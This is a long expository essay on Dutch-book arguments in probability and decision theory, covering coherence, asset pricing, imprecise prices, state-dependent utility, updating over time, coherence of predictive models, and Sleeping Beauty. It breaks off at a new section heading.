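Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.90 in "A and B". This is a mistake, because "A and B" can't be more probable than A. But if nobody offers a bet on "A and B", nobody can use the mistake to exploit the agent. The prices for A and B fit a probability distribution, and the credence of 0.90 doesn't affect the agent's gains or losses.

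A defender of the Dutch-book argument might reply that everyday life involves many bets that bookmakers don't offer. Ramsey remarked that whenever we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run. If A is that the train runs and B is that the museum at the other end is open, the fare is the price of a bet on both. The agent might pay 0.80 for a trip that is worth 1 to it if both are true and nothing otherwise. It overpays by its own standards, but it still gains if the train runs and the museum is open. Only someone who traded with the agent both in trips and in bets on A or on B could be sure of a profit.

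The same method works for called-off bets. With the prices above, a bet on B that the seller refunds unless A happens must cost the price of "A and B" divided by 0.60, so it can have any price from 0.50 to 1. If the existing prices allow the condition to have probability 0, any price for the called-off bet is coherent.

The ends of these intervals are coherent only because a Dutch book has to win in every state. If the agent prices "A and B" at 0.60, the same as A, a bookmaker can sell the agent a bet on "A and B" and buy a bet on A from the agent for the same amount. The bookmaker never loses, and gains 1 if A happens without B. Nau calls prices strictly coherent if they also rule out trades like this, in which the agent loses in some state and gains in none. Strictly coherent prices must fit a distribution that gives every state a positive probability, so the price of "A and B" must be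 strictly between 0.30 and 0.60. De Finetti preferred the weaker requirement because he thought a theory of infinitely many alternatives needs probabilities of zero. Nau argues that strict coherence is closer to ordinary standards of behaviour in any experiment people could carry out, since such experiments are finite.

### Options, state prices and incomplete markets

Financial economists use the strict version, in which an arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing, never loses money and makes money in at least one state.

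Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth 120, 100 or 80 next year, and traders can borrow and lend without interest. A call option with a strike of 100 gives its owner the right to buy the share for 100 next year. It will be worth 20 if the share rises and nothing otherwise.

A state price is today's price for a contract that pays 1 in one state and nothing in the others. Let u, m and d be the state prices for 120, 100 and 80. A certain payment of 1 costs 1, so u + m + d = 1. The share costs 100, so 120u + 100m + 80d = 100. These equations give u = d. The option costs 20u, and u can be anything above 0 and below 0.5, so any option price between 0 and 10 is consistent with no arbitrage.

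To rule out riskless profits, the option must cost less than 10, because a trader can spend 10 on a portfolio that will never be worth less than the option. The trader buys half a share for 50, borrowing 40 of it, and next year the portfolio is worth 20, 10 or 0. Anyone who could sell the option for 10 or more could buy this portfolio with the proceeds and never lose. The option must also cost more than 0, because a free option might pay off and can't lose money. One trader may be almost certain that the share will rise and another that it will fall, but neither can make a riskless profit if the option costs 1 or 9.

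Suppose the option now starts trading at 4. Since 20u = 4, the state prices must be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and every contract on the share's final value now has a single price. For example, a bet that pays 1 if the share ends at 100 and nothing if it ends at 120 or 80 must cost 0.60, because a trader can build it by buying a twentieth of a share for 5, borrowing 4 and selling a tenth of an option for 0.40.

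A market is complete if traders can build every possible payoff over the states from the assets they trade, and incomplete otherwise. With three states, they need three assets, none of which they can build from the other two. A market with only cash and the share is therefore incomplete, and adding the option completes it.

The two fundamental theorems of asset pricing describe such markets in general. In their simplest form, they assume a single period, finitely many states and no trading costs. The first is that a market has no arbitrage if and only if some set of positive state prices reproduces the price of every traded asset. The second is that a market without arbitrage is complete if and only if exactly one such set exists. State prices divided by their sum form a probability distribution, which economists call risk-neutral because a trader who had these probabilities as credences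 and didn't mind risk would find every asset fairly priced.

The first theorem is the Dutch-book theorem and its converse, with strict coherence in place of coherence. The example shows why the second holds. In a complete market, traders can build the contract that pays 1 in a given state, so its price is fixed. In an incomplete market, we can shift the state prices slightly without changing the price of anything traded. With only cash and the share, adding 0.1 to u and d and subtracting 0.2 from m gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the share still costs 100.

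In *Constructive Probability*, Albanese (2026) treats de Finetti's theorem and the first asset-pricing theorem as the same theorem in two vocabularies. This is right, except that the condition Albanese calls de Finetti's coherence also excludes bets that cost nothing, cannot lose and might win. De Finetti's own condition excludes only sure losses, so it allows state prices of zero.

Real markets are incomplete. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, attribute this partly to trading costs and partly to the impossibility of maintaining active markets in enough securities to cover every state. They suspect the main reason is that people don't have a definite price for everything. If people did, Nau and McCardle argue, every chance meeting would set off "a flurry of barter and gambling". Most people avoid small bets, which suggests that they have no single price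 at which they would take either side.

### Different prices for buying and selling

Cedric Smith in 1961 and Peter Walley in 1991 developed theories of coherence for agents like this. An agent's lower price for a contract is the most it will pay to buy the contract, and its upper price is the least it will accept to sell it. The agent has no commitment to trade at prices between the two.

Nau and McCardle prove the corresponding Dutch-book theorem. An agent with lower and upper prices avoids a sure loss if and only if at least one probability distribution puts the average payoff of every contract between its lower and upper price. The proof again uses a separating hyperplane.

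There are usually many such distributions, and any mixture of two of them is another. If an agent will buy a bet on rain at 0.30 and sell it at 0.50, every probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.50 fits its prices. Only one distribution fits if the agent's lower and upper prices are equal for every state. An agent with single prices of 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, and no opinion about how they are related, has a lower price of 0.30 and an upper price of 0.60 for "A and B". For a trader who knows only the share's price, the same calculation gives limits of 0 and 10 for the option.

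Walley requires more than avoiding sure loss. Suppose an agent will pay up to 0.30 for a bet on Stewball, 0.30 for a bet on Molly and 0.50 for a bet on "Stewball or Molly", and every bet will be settled. Nobody can guarantee it a loss. But the agent would pay 0.60 for the two separate bets, which together pay the same as the combined bet, so 0.50 is not really the most it will pay for that payoff. Under Walley's conditions, as Kerkvliet and Meester state them, the lower price of two contracts together must be at least the sum of their separate lower prices, a contract twice as large must have twice the lower price, and no lower price may fall below the contract's smallest payoff. They also prove that lower prices meeting these conditions form a probability distribution over events exactly when the agent's lower and upper prices for each event are equal.

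A market made up of several such agents can have a narrower price range than any one of them. Suppose one trader's probabilities for rain run from 0.20 to 0.50, a second's from 0.40 to 0.70 and a third's from 0.30 to 0.45. An outsider can sell a bet on rain to the second trader at 0.40 and buy one from the third at 0.45, so the market's range is 0.40 to 0.45, where all three traders' ranges overlap. If the traders had no probability in common, the outsider could make a certain profit, as the bookmaker did from the husband and wife. Trading also moves wealth between the traders, which can make the market's later prices depend on its history, as with an agent that has internal state.

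An agent whose buying and selling prices differ may pass up a certain gain. The agent that buys a bet on rain at 0.30 and sells it at 0.50 will pay at most 0.50 for a bet on dry weather. Suppose somebody offers it a bet on rain for 0.40 and, a minute later, a bet on dry weather for 0.55. Each costs more than the agent's buying price, so it may refuse both, although together they cost 0.95 and are certain to pay 1. An agent with a single credence in rain would accept at least one, because it buys the first if its credence is above 0.40 and the second if its credence is below 0.45. Adam Elga used a case like this in his 2010 paper *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* to argue that a rational agent needs precise credences. In his version, the agent knows that both offers are coming and cares only about money.

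A defender of separate prices can reply that the agent should judge the offers as a pair. Accepting both is favorable under every distribution in its set, so it can plan to accept both and then do so. Elga objects that the second bet has the same terms whether or not the agent accepted the first, so the earlier choice should not affect whether it may refuse. But the gap between the agent's prices permits it to refuse without obliging it to, so accepting the second bet as part of a plan violates none of its commitments. An agent that automatically refuses every bet in the gap does forgo the 0.05, but it ends with what it had at the start, so it has not been Dutch-booked.

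### When money is worth more in some states

Even a complete set of single prices doesn't reveal what an agent believes. Suppose an agent thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and money is worth twice as much to it if it rains. The agent considers paying x for a bet that pays 1 if it rains. If each unit of money counts as 2 in rain and 1 in dry weather, the expected value of the payoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the expected cost is (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1)x = 1.5x. These are equal when x = 2/3, so the agent's price for rain is 2/3. By the same reasoning, its price for dry weather is 1/3.

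These prices are coherent. In general, if p(s) is the agent's credence in a state and v(s) is the value to it of a little more money there, the price of a small bet on the state is

π(s) = p(s)v(s) / [p(1)v(1) + … + p(n)v(n)].

The prices π(s) always add up to 1, and the Dutch-book theorem applies to them and not to p(s). Many combinations of credence and value give the same prices.

| Credence in rain | Value of money in rain, relative to dry weather | Price for rain |
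|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

No set of small money bets on the weather can distinguish these three agents. An agent can also quote coherent prices when its credences don't add up to 1. If Alan used both his credences about whales, 0.60 and 0.50, to weigh each bet as Hedden recommends, he would quote 0.60/1.10 and 0.50/1.10, or about 0.545 and 0.455. Those prices add up to 1, so a bookmaker could not exploit them.

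Money can vary in value for ordinary reasons. An ice-cream seller will have 100 if it stays dry but only 50 if it rains. If an extra coin matters to her in inverse proportion to what she already has, it matters twice as much in rain. De Finetti hoped to avoid such effects by keeping the stakes small. He assumed that the agent's attitude to risk makes no practical difference if the payoffs are small enough, and called this the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that small payoffs are not enough. If the ice-cream seller thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, her price for rain is 2/3 even for a bet of one penny, because her income from ice cream already depends on the weather. Kadane and Winkler add a second condition, that the agent's fortune apart from the bets is independent of the events in question.

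Small stakes do solve a different problem, that of risk aversion. Menahem Yaari argued in 1985 that an agent can avoid Dutch books only if it is indifferent to risk. Nau and McCardle reply that his argument assumes each trade leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, which is reasonable only for small trades. An agent can therefore have coherent prices for small bets and still turn down large risks.

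A year later, in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane and Winkler compared three ways of finding out an expert's probability for an event. The expert can compare a prize that depends on the event with the same prize in a lottery, state a number and be paid by a scoring rule based on that number and the outcome, or price a promissory note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. If money has constant value to the expert, all three methods reveal the probability. If money is worth less to the expert as they get richer, and they have no other stake in the event, the lottery still works, but scoring rules and promissory notes give the right answer only in the limit as the payoffs shrink to zero. If the expert does have another stake, all three can go wrong.

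This result is awkward because people often want a probability from someone with a stake in the outcome. For example, a geologist's opinion about a gold deposit is useful, but the geologist's reputation may depend on whether the gold is there.

In a complete market the problem is worse. Suppose two traders each have 100 whether or not it rains, and each values extra money in inverse proportion to their wealth. One has a credence of 0.80 in rain and the other 0.40. They trade until neither wants to continue, at which point a bet on rain costs 0.60.

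| After trading | Wealth if it rains | Wealth if it stays dry | Credence in rain | Price for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 133.33 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second trader | 66.67 | 150 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both traders now quote a price of 0.60, although one believes that rain is twice as likely as the other does. Kadane and Winkler call this kind of result "startling and unreasonable". Nau and McCardle find it natural, since the traders have already expressed their disagreement through their holdings. An observer who knew how each trader's value of money depends on wealth could calculate both credences from the table. But Nau and McCardle think it generally impractical, if not impossible, to know both an agent's utility function and its wealth in every state.

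Many decisions should be based on the market's prices anyway. In an example from Nau and McCardle, a company can build a plant for $104, which will return $180 next year in good conditions and $60 in bad ones. Interest is 8 per cent. A share that costs $20 will be worth $36 or $12 in the same conditions, which makes the risk-neutral probability of good conditions 0.40, although the manager's credence is 0.50. For a fee, the company can wait until next year to decide whether to build, when the plant will cost $112.32 including interest. Waiting is therefore worth $67.68 next year in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. The company should pay no more than $25.07 for the right to wait, because it can get the same payoffs for that amount by buying 2.82 shares, partly with a loan of $31.33. If the manager instead weighted the $67.68 by 0.50 and discounted it at the share's expected return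 of 20 per cent, he or she would value waiting at $28.20, which is too much.

### What can still be recovered

Savage hoped to get around the problem by assuming that some outcomes have the same value in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in their 1990 paper *State-Dependent Utilities* that the resulting probabilities depend on which outcomes are treated as constant. Their example uses currencies, and is given here with simpler numbers. A euro will be worth either one dollar or two. An agent will pay $0.50 for a contract that pays $1 if the euro is strong, and the same for one that pays $1 if it is weak. In dollars, its probability for the strong euro seems to be 1/2. But a contract that pays €1 if the euro is strong is then worth $1 to the agent, and a certain euro is worth $1.50, so the agent will pay two thirds of a euro for that contract. In euros,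 its probability for the strong euro seems to be 2/3. The agent's preferences are the same in both calculations, and they don't determine which currency to treat as constant.

One can recover an agent's credence by asking about more than its actual bets. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) proposed also asking what the agent would prefer if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. Suppose an agent would pay 2/3 for a bet on rain if rain had a probability of 1/2. Money is then worth twice as much to it in rain. If its actual price for the bet is 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, halving those odds gives its credence, which is 2 to 1, or 2/3. The axioms require the agent's actual and hypothetical preferences to be consistent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem using imaginary acts in which a separate experiment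 selects both the state and the prize.

Both methods give a unique answer, but the additional choices are hypothetical. Nobody can set the probability of rain to 1/2 on request, so the observer has to rely on the agent's report of what it would choose, and no bookmaker can exploit the agent if those answers don't fit its actual prices.

Actual prices still carry some information about credences. If money has some value in every state, a state has a positive price exactly when the agent gives it a positive credence. If an observer knows that money is worth between half and twice as much in rain as in dry weather, a price of 2/3 for rain means that the agent's credence in rain is between 1/2 and 4/5. And if the value of money depends only on the weather, bets on a coin toss that is independent of the weather reveal the agent's credence in heads.

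Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, thinks the search for pure credences is a mistake. De Finetti defined probabilities as rates for betting money, and Nau thinks only such rates exist. Nau argues that their dependence on the value of money is harmless for statistics and decision-making. In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, Nau (2025) makes the absence of arbitrage the most elementary axiom of rationality for individuals, small groups of competitors and whole markets.

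Nau's best evidence is his 2005 demonstration that an agent can apply Bayes' rule directly to its betting rates if, given whether the hypothesis is true, it has no stake in the experiment's result and no influence over it. The earlier agent had a credence of 1/2 in rain and a price of 2/3. Suppose it sees a barometer fall, which happens with probability 0.8 before rain and 0.2 before dry weather. Its credence in rain rises to 0.8, and since money is worth twice as much to it in rain, its price rises to 1.6/1.8, or 8/9. Applying Bayes' rule to the old price also gives 8/9, without using the credence. The odds implied by the price rise from 2:1 to 8:1, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's credence can still tell that it considers a fall four times as likely before rain.

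This makes a strong case that an agent can trade well without separating its beliefs from its need for money, but it is less convincing when other people want to use those beliefs. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella wants to know how likely the ice-cream seller thinks rain is, not how badly she would need money if it rained. Credences also seem to exist when no money is involved. If the ice-cream seller sold her business tomorrow, her price for a bet on rain would change even though her opinion about the weather stayed the same.

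When an agent's buying and selling prices differ and the value of money varies by state, a set of probability distributions is not enough to describe its preferences. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* keeps a standard set of axioms for preferences except the assumption that the agent can compare every two options. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may vary with the state. At least one member of the set must combine a probability distribution with a utility that is the same in every state, but the others need not. To exclude the others, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that outcomes have the same value in every state.

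## What if the agent cannot tell exactly what it has learned?

When the barometer fell, the agent in the last example raised its credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.8, which had been its credence in rain given a fall. Philosophers call this conditionalisation, which means setting the new credence in each claim equal to the old credence in it given the evidence. The basic Dutch-book theorem doesn't require conditionalisation, because it covers only the prices an agent has at one time. David Lewis devised a further argument, first reported by Paul Teller in 1973, that an agent who plans to update in any other way is open to a sure loss.

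### A Dutch book spread over a morning

Suppose the same agent values money equally in any weather. It has a credence of 0.5 that the barometer will fall by noon and 0.8 in rain given a fall, but it plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in rain if it sees the barometer fall. In the morning, a bookmaker sells it a bet on rain for 0.80, with a refund if the barometer doesn't fall, and a side bet for 0.10 that pays 0.20 if the barometer falls. If it does fall, he buys a bet on rain from the agent at noon for 0.60.

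| Agent's net result | Fall, then rain | Fall, then dry | No fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off bet on rain, bought at 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Bet on rain, sold at noon for 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | no trade |
| Side bet on a fall, bought for 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| All bets together | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If the price falls, the agent sells for 0.60 what it bought for 0.80 and loses 0.20. The side bet spreads this loss over both cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general recipe, the loss is the gap between the two prices multiplied by the credence in the evidence.

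Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. If the agent conditionalises, the payoffs from its morning trades average to zero under its morning credences. So do the payoffs from its noon trades, because its noon prices are its morning credences given what the barometer did. The total payoff therefore can't be negative in every state.

The argument adds three assumptions to those of the basic theorem. One is that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning they exclude one another and cover every case. The barometer either falls or it doesn't, and the agent will learn which. If the agent might forget to look, the bookmaker couldn't count on buying the bet back for 0.60.

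Another assumption is that the agent and the bookmaker both see which evidence has arrived. The bookmaker needs this evidence to know whether to make the noon trade. But if he knew more than the agent, he would be profiting like an insider trader, whose victims need not be irrational.

The third assumption is that the agent has a fixed plan and the bookmaker knows it. If the agent were going to move to 0.9 instead of 0.6, the bookmaker would have to reverse every trade. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that no such strategy works against someone who has no plan and simply ends up at 0.6. The argument therefore counts against planning to depart from conditionalisation, not against every departure from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the fault as less like an inconsistency than the one in the basic theorem, because the agent's morning price for the called-off bet conflicts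 only with a price it expects to have later.

### Evidence that overlaps

*Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell, 2022) describes a woman waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. If it is the friend, the woman will recognise the face and be sure. If it is the stranger, she won't be able to tell which of the two it is, and she won't notice that she has failed to recognise anyone.

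Suppose for now that she always responds correctly to what she learns. In the good state, she learns that the person is her friend, and conditionalising raises her credence from 0.5 to 1. In the bad state, she learns nothing, so her credence stays at 0.5. A bookmaker can profit in both states by buying half a bet on "friend" from her beforehand and selling her a whole one afterwards, each at the price she thinks fair at the time.

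| Her net result | Friend | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Half a bet on "friend", sold beforehand for 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Whole bet on "friend", bought afterwards | 0 (price 1) | −0.50 (price 0.50) |
| Both together | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The evidence she might receive doesn't form a partition, because "It is my friend" and the empty claim she learns in the bad state are both true when the friend comes in.

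She could, however, look at her own price. If she sees that she is offering 0.50 instead of 1, she can work out that the person must be a stranger. Isaacs and Russell consider a similar suggestion, that she should check whether she feels sure, and their character replies that her feelings about her own feelings are just as unclear. That reply is less believable for a number on a betting slip than for a feeling, so the literal bet needs an agent who can't tell what her own prices are or what her evidence is.

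Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* gives an example that does not assume the agent is unable to tell what it has learned. A hidden object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and an agent gives each a credence of 1/3. The agent knows it will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical, but not both. Conditionalising on either fact raises its credence in a green sphere to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a bet on a green sphere from the agent for 1/3 and sell it back for 1/2, whichever fact the agent learns.

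Gallow uses this case to argue that two principles conflict. The first is that the right response to evidence depends only on prior credences and the evidence received, not on what else the agent might have learned. The second is that being open to a sure loss is always irrational. An agent who will learn the object's colour faces a partition, and must respond to "green" with a credence of 1/2 to avoid a sure loss. An agent who will learn its shape must respond to "spherical" in the same way. By the first principle, the agent who will learn either "green" or "spherical" must give these responses too, but they expose it to a sure loss. So either one of the principles is false or cases like this never arise.

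What an agent should believe often depends on what else it might have learned. Suppose that when the object is a green sphere, a fair coin decides whether the agent learns its colour or its shape. If the agent learns "green", its credence in a green sphere should stay at 1/3, because a green cube always leads to "green" and a green sphere does so only half the time. If the agent instead always learns "green" when the object is green, its credence should be 1/2 after "green" and 0 after "spherical". Both pairs of responses are safe from a Dutch book, and Gallow shows that they lie on a curve of safe pairs. The Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door with no prize behind it, has the same structure.

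### Updating on having learned something

The agent gets these safe responses by updating on the fact that it has learned the object is green, instead of on the fact that the object is green. *Accurate Updating* traces this rule to two 1998 papers by Matthias Hild. Facts about what an agent has learned always form a partition, because the agent has exactly one body of total evidence. In the café, the rule makes the woman certain that the person is her friend in the good state and certain that the person is a stranger in the bad one, so the bookmaker no longer profits.

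But in the bad state she has to become certain because she has learned nothing, and she can't detect that she has learned nothing. Gallow objects that if it were rational for her to be certain that she had learned nothing about the person, she would have learned something, and the case would not be as described.

Lewis held a related view, that each piece of evidence an ideal agent might receive describes a course of experience in full detail, so no two of them are compatible. Gallow replies that people who look at the night sky don't learn that exactly 1,157 stars are in view. It would be irrational for them to become certain of that number without counting, even if it happened to be right.

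The dispute is partly about whether your total evidence always entails what your total evidence is. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, calls people who think it does internalists about evidence, and people who deny it externalists. Timothy Williamson's best-known example for externalism is a quick glance at an unmarked clock. You learn roughly where the hand points, but you can't tell exactly which positions the glance has ruled out.

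An externalist can keep conditionalisation and deny that this kind of exploitation is a sign of irrationality. David Christensen, who compared a person's beliefs at different times to those of a husband and wife, holds this view about Dutch books over time in general, and Williamson follows him. In his paper on Dutch books, Gallow leaves open whether to amend conditionalisation or to reject the premise that rational agents can't be exploited. But in the abstract of his later paper, he recommends that externalists give up conditionalisation.

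In a talk whose abstract appears in Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *The Jowett Society (Week 2, MT18)* (2018), Das identifies two constraints that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for an updating plan to be safe from Dutch books. He argues that the Dutch-book argument is in tension with externalism, and that this tension casts doubt on using the argument to justify any updating plan.

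Isaacs and Russell argue from accuracy instead of bets, and they allow for mistakes in carrying out a plan. In their full version of the café, the woman never takes her friend for a stranger, but half the time she takes a stranger for her friend. She sees her friend with probability 1/2, a stranger she takes for her friend with probability 1/4, and a stranger she recognises as a stranger with probability 1/4. If she plans to be certain of "friend" whenever she sees her friend, she will often be certain of something false. The plan with the best expected accuracy is to have a credence of 2/3 in "friend" when she sees her friend and to be certain of "stranger" when she sees a stranger. She will also end up with a credence of 2/3 in "friend" when she mistakes a stranger for her friend.

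This plan also happens to protect her from a Dutch book, because 2/3 and 0 are her original credences in "friend" given whom she takes the person to be. If she planned to conditionalise on what she learned, she would lose at least 0.25 on the bets in the table in each of the three cases. Schwarz, discussing the paper, notes that people who may confuse one piece of evidence with another can plan to conditionalise and end up doing something else. Conditionalising is still sometimes the best plan. In Isaacs and Russell's example, someone reading a clock is equally likely to guess the hand's true position or either of the neighbouring positions. The reader's best plan is to conditionalise on the hand being within one step of where it really is.

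### Present credences as averages of later ones

*Superconditioning* (2024) points out that conditionalisation requires a claim that fully captures the learning experience. Sometimes there is no such claim. Suppose the agent glimpses the barometer across a dim room, and its credence that the barometer has fallen rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Richard Jeffrey proposed that the agent should keep its conditional credences in rain, which were 0.8 given a fall and 0.2 given no fall, and average them, weighted by its new credences in a fall and no fall. Its credence in rain is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

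A bookmaker can exploit an agent who plans to abandon those conditional credences. If the agent's price for the called-off bet on rain will drop from 0.80 to 0.60 after any glimpse, the bookmaker can sell it the bet before the glimpse and buy the bet back afterwards, with the same side bet as before. But Jeffrey's rule has the same weakness as ordinary conditionalisation. If the agent knows that a glimpse of Gallow's object will make it more confident either that the object is green or that the object is spherical, its credence that the object is a green sphere will go up in both cases.

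Catonini and Lanzani's *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* considers an agent who makes one bet after each discovery. It counts a set of bets as a Dutch book if the agent can lose and can never gain. It proves that an agent avoids such books if and only if its present credences are a weighted average of the credences it may have next, and it never considers a state possible when its latest discovery rules that state out.

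The proof resembles that of the basic theorem, with possible later credences in place of states. If the agent's present list of prices is not an average of the possible later lists, a flat surface separates it from all of them. The agent then values some package of bets more now than it will after any discovery, so the bookmaker can sell the agent that package now and buy it back later for less. In the green sphere example, the present credence is 1/3 and both possible later credences are 1/2, so no average of the later credences equals the present one.

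The café case breaks the other part of the condition, because in the bad state the woman still thinks the person may be her friend, even though she would have recognised her friend. Her present credence of 0.5 is still an average of 1 and 0.5, with all the weight on 0.5.

An agent can't always repair a failure of averaging by changing its present credence. Gallow reports that Hild imagined someone in the position of the green-sphere agent who reasons, "Whatever I learn, my credence will rise to 1/2, so it should be 1/2 now." But once it is 1/2, with the rest divided equally between the other two objects, conditionalising on either fact would raise it to 2/3. If the agent then adopted 2/3, conditionalising would raise it to 4/5. Repeating this adjustment would push the credence towards certainty, which nothing the agent knows justifies.

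The averaging condition is close to a principle that van Fraassen called Reflection, which requires your credence in a claim, given that your later credence in it will be r, to be r. Christensen's counterexample is someone who has just taken a drug that will convince them within the hour that they can fly. A bookmaker can buy from them now, for next to nothing, a bet that pays 1 if they can fly, and sell it back for nearly 1 once the drug has worked. They will lose money, but it would be absurd to avoid this by believing now that they can fly. The same is true of people who expect to forget something. A failure of averaging shows that present and later credences conflict, but the present ones may be reasonable.

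Averaging can also hold when an agent badly misjudges its evidence. Suppose the barometer is broken and falls half the time whatever the weather, but the agent still moves to 0.8 in rain after a fall and to 0.2 otherwise. These average to its original 0.5, so nobody can guarantee it a loss. But a bookmaker who knows about the fault can sell it a bet on rain for 0.80 after a fall, and a bet on dry weather for 0.80 if there is no fall. Rain or dry, the agent wins 0.20 half the time and loses 0.80 the other half, an average loss of 0.30. Catonini and Lanzani prove that any error of this kind about how states produce evidence exposes an agent to expected losses in every state. As in the referee's game with the biased coin, the result assumes that the true statistical model is given.

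They also apply expected losses to agents who never had a prior. Larry takes the first bus to one of three places where there may be fireworks, and finds none. At the marina he thinks the main square more likely than the park, at the park he favours the marina, and at the square he favours the park. In each place he would accept a bet that wins him 9 if the fireworks are at his favourite and loses him 10 if they are not. Wherever the fireworks are, the bus is equally likely to have taken him to either of the two wrong places. He wins 9 at one and loses 10 at the other, so he loses on average.

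### Measuring the mismatch in predictive models

In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, the averaging condition is stricter because the weights must be the model's own probabilities for the data it will see next. In the earlier example, the forecast of 0.60 for rain on Sunday lies between the two possible later forecasts, 0.70 and 0.40, so some weighted average of them equals 0.60. But the model considers the two later forecasts equally likely, which gives an average of 0.55, and the gap of 0.05 allows a bookmaker to make a sure profit.

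The paper calculates the maximum for this profit if the model must always hold enough money to pay the most it could owe on the contracts it has sold. Suppose the model starts with 1, and the bookmaker trades contracts that pay up to *a*. After the first trades the model has 1 − 0.05*a*, which must be at least *a*. The largest possible *a* is therefore 1/1.05, and the loss is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent of the model's wealth. In general, the largest share of its wealth that any set of trades at the model's prices can extract is D/(1 + D), where D is the largest difference between an event's probability in the present forecast and its probability in the average later forecast.

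Since D is hard to estimate from a limited number of simulated updates, the paper also introduces an "incoherence ratio", which is the squared distance between the present forecast and the average later forecast, divided by the variance of the later forecasts. For Sunday's rain it is 0.05² / 0.15², or 1/9. Calculating the ratio requires only simulated updates of the model on data that the model itself generates, so it needs no test set.

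A separate statistical test for incoherence works as a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next simulated update will shift the forecast in the average direction of past updates. If the model is coherent, these bets are fair, and the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The test therefore rejects coherence if the wealth reaches 20.

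Exact Bayesian methods passed this test every time, but many popular methods were far from coherent on real tables of data. On regression problems, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.90, and nearest-neighbour prediction had a median ratio of 0.47. A model can also predict very well and still be open to a Dutch book. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables, was the most accurate method on seven of eight datasets. Yet on every classification dataset, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a standard approximation to Bayesian updating that was usually less accurate.

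Incoherence has practical effects even when no bookmaker is present. Some systems choose which data to collect next by estimating what will most reduce their uncertainty. One formula subtracts the expected uncertainty after the update from the uncertainty of the present forecast. Another makes the same subtraction from the uncertainty of the average later forecast. For a coherent model, the two formulas give the same result. In simulated classification tasks with eight approximate models, they led to different choices in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, and the formula based on the present forecast did worse on average. In a simpler regression experiment, one approximate model collected worse data with this formula than random selection would have, but nearly matched exact Bayesian updating with the other.

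The incoherence ratio tracked how much the two formulas diverged, but it did not predict the loss from a wrong choice, which depended on how accurate the model was.

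## What if bets are accepted at moments that share no memory?

Philosophers use the name "package principle" for the claim that bets that are each acceptable on their own are also acceptable together. An agent who accepts the bets in a Dutch book one at a time is at fault for the total loss only if this principle holds. It does hold for an agent who considers all the bets at once, if the payoffs are in utility.

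The principle also requires the agent to know what the package contains. An agent who remembers the four bets it already holds can value a fifth as an addition to them. An agent with no memory can still take the whole package into account if it planned for the series beforehand and sticks to the plan. Without memory or a plan, the agent values each bet as if it were the only one.

### Sleeping Beauty

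Sleeping Beauty agrees to take part in an experiment. On Sunday an experimenter puts her to sleep and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between he gives her a pill that makes her forget Monday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes up, what should her credence in heads be?

Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If the coin landed tails, she can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should think them equally likely. The experimenter could also toss the coin on Monday night, since he needs the result only on Tuesday. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, as with any fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. It follows that heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are all equally likely. David Lewis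 replied that Beauty always knew she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing new by waking and her credence should stay at 1/2. People who agree with Elga are called thirders, and people who agree with Lewis are called halfers.

Christopher Hitchcock made a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) presents a later version by the philosopher Briggs, where e is a small positive amount that makes each bet slightly attractive.

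| Beauty's net result | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 + 2e | 15 + e |
| Monday bet | 10 + e | −10 + e |
| Tuesday bet | no bet | −10 + e |
| All bets together | −5 + 3e | −5 + 3e |

With a credence of 1/2, Beauty expects to gain 1.5e from the Sunday bet and e from each bet she is offered on waking, so she accepts them all. If e is 0.10, she loses 4.70 however the coin lands. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything she doesn't. He could sleep and wake when she does, take the same pill, and offer the waking bet each time he wakes. A thirder would refuse that bet because she values it at e − 10/3.

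On Sunday, even a halfer can see that accepting a bet at every awakening would be a bad plan. The plan pays 10 + e on heads and −20 + 2e on tails, an average loss of 5 − 1.5e. The package principle fails here because tails adds a second copy of the bet, and Beauty can't tell whether she has already accepted the first.

### Is the credence or the decision theory at fault?

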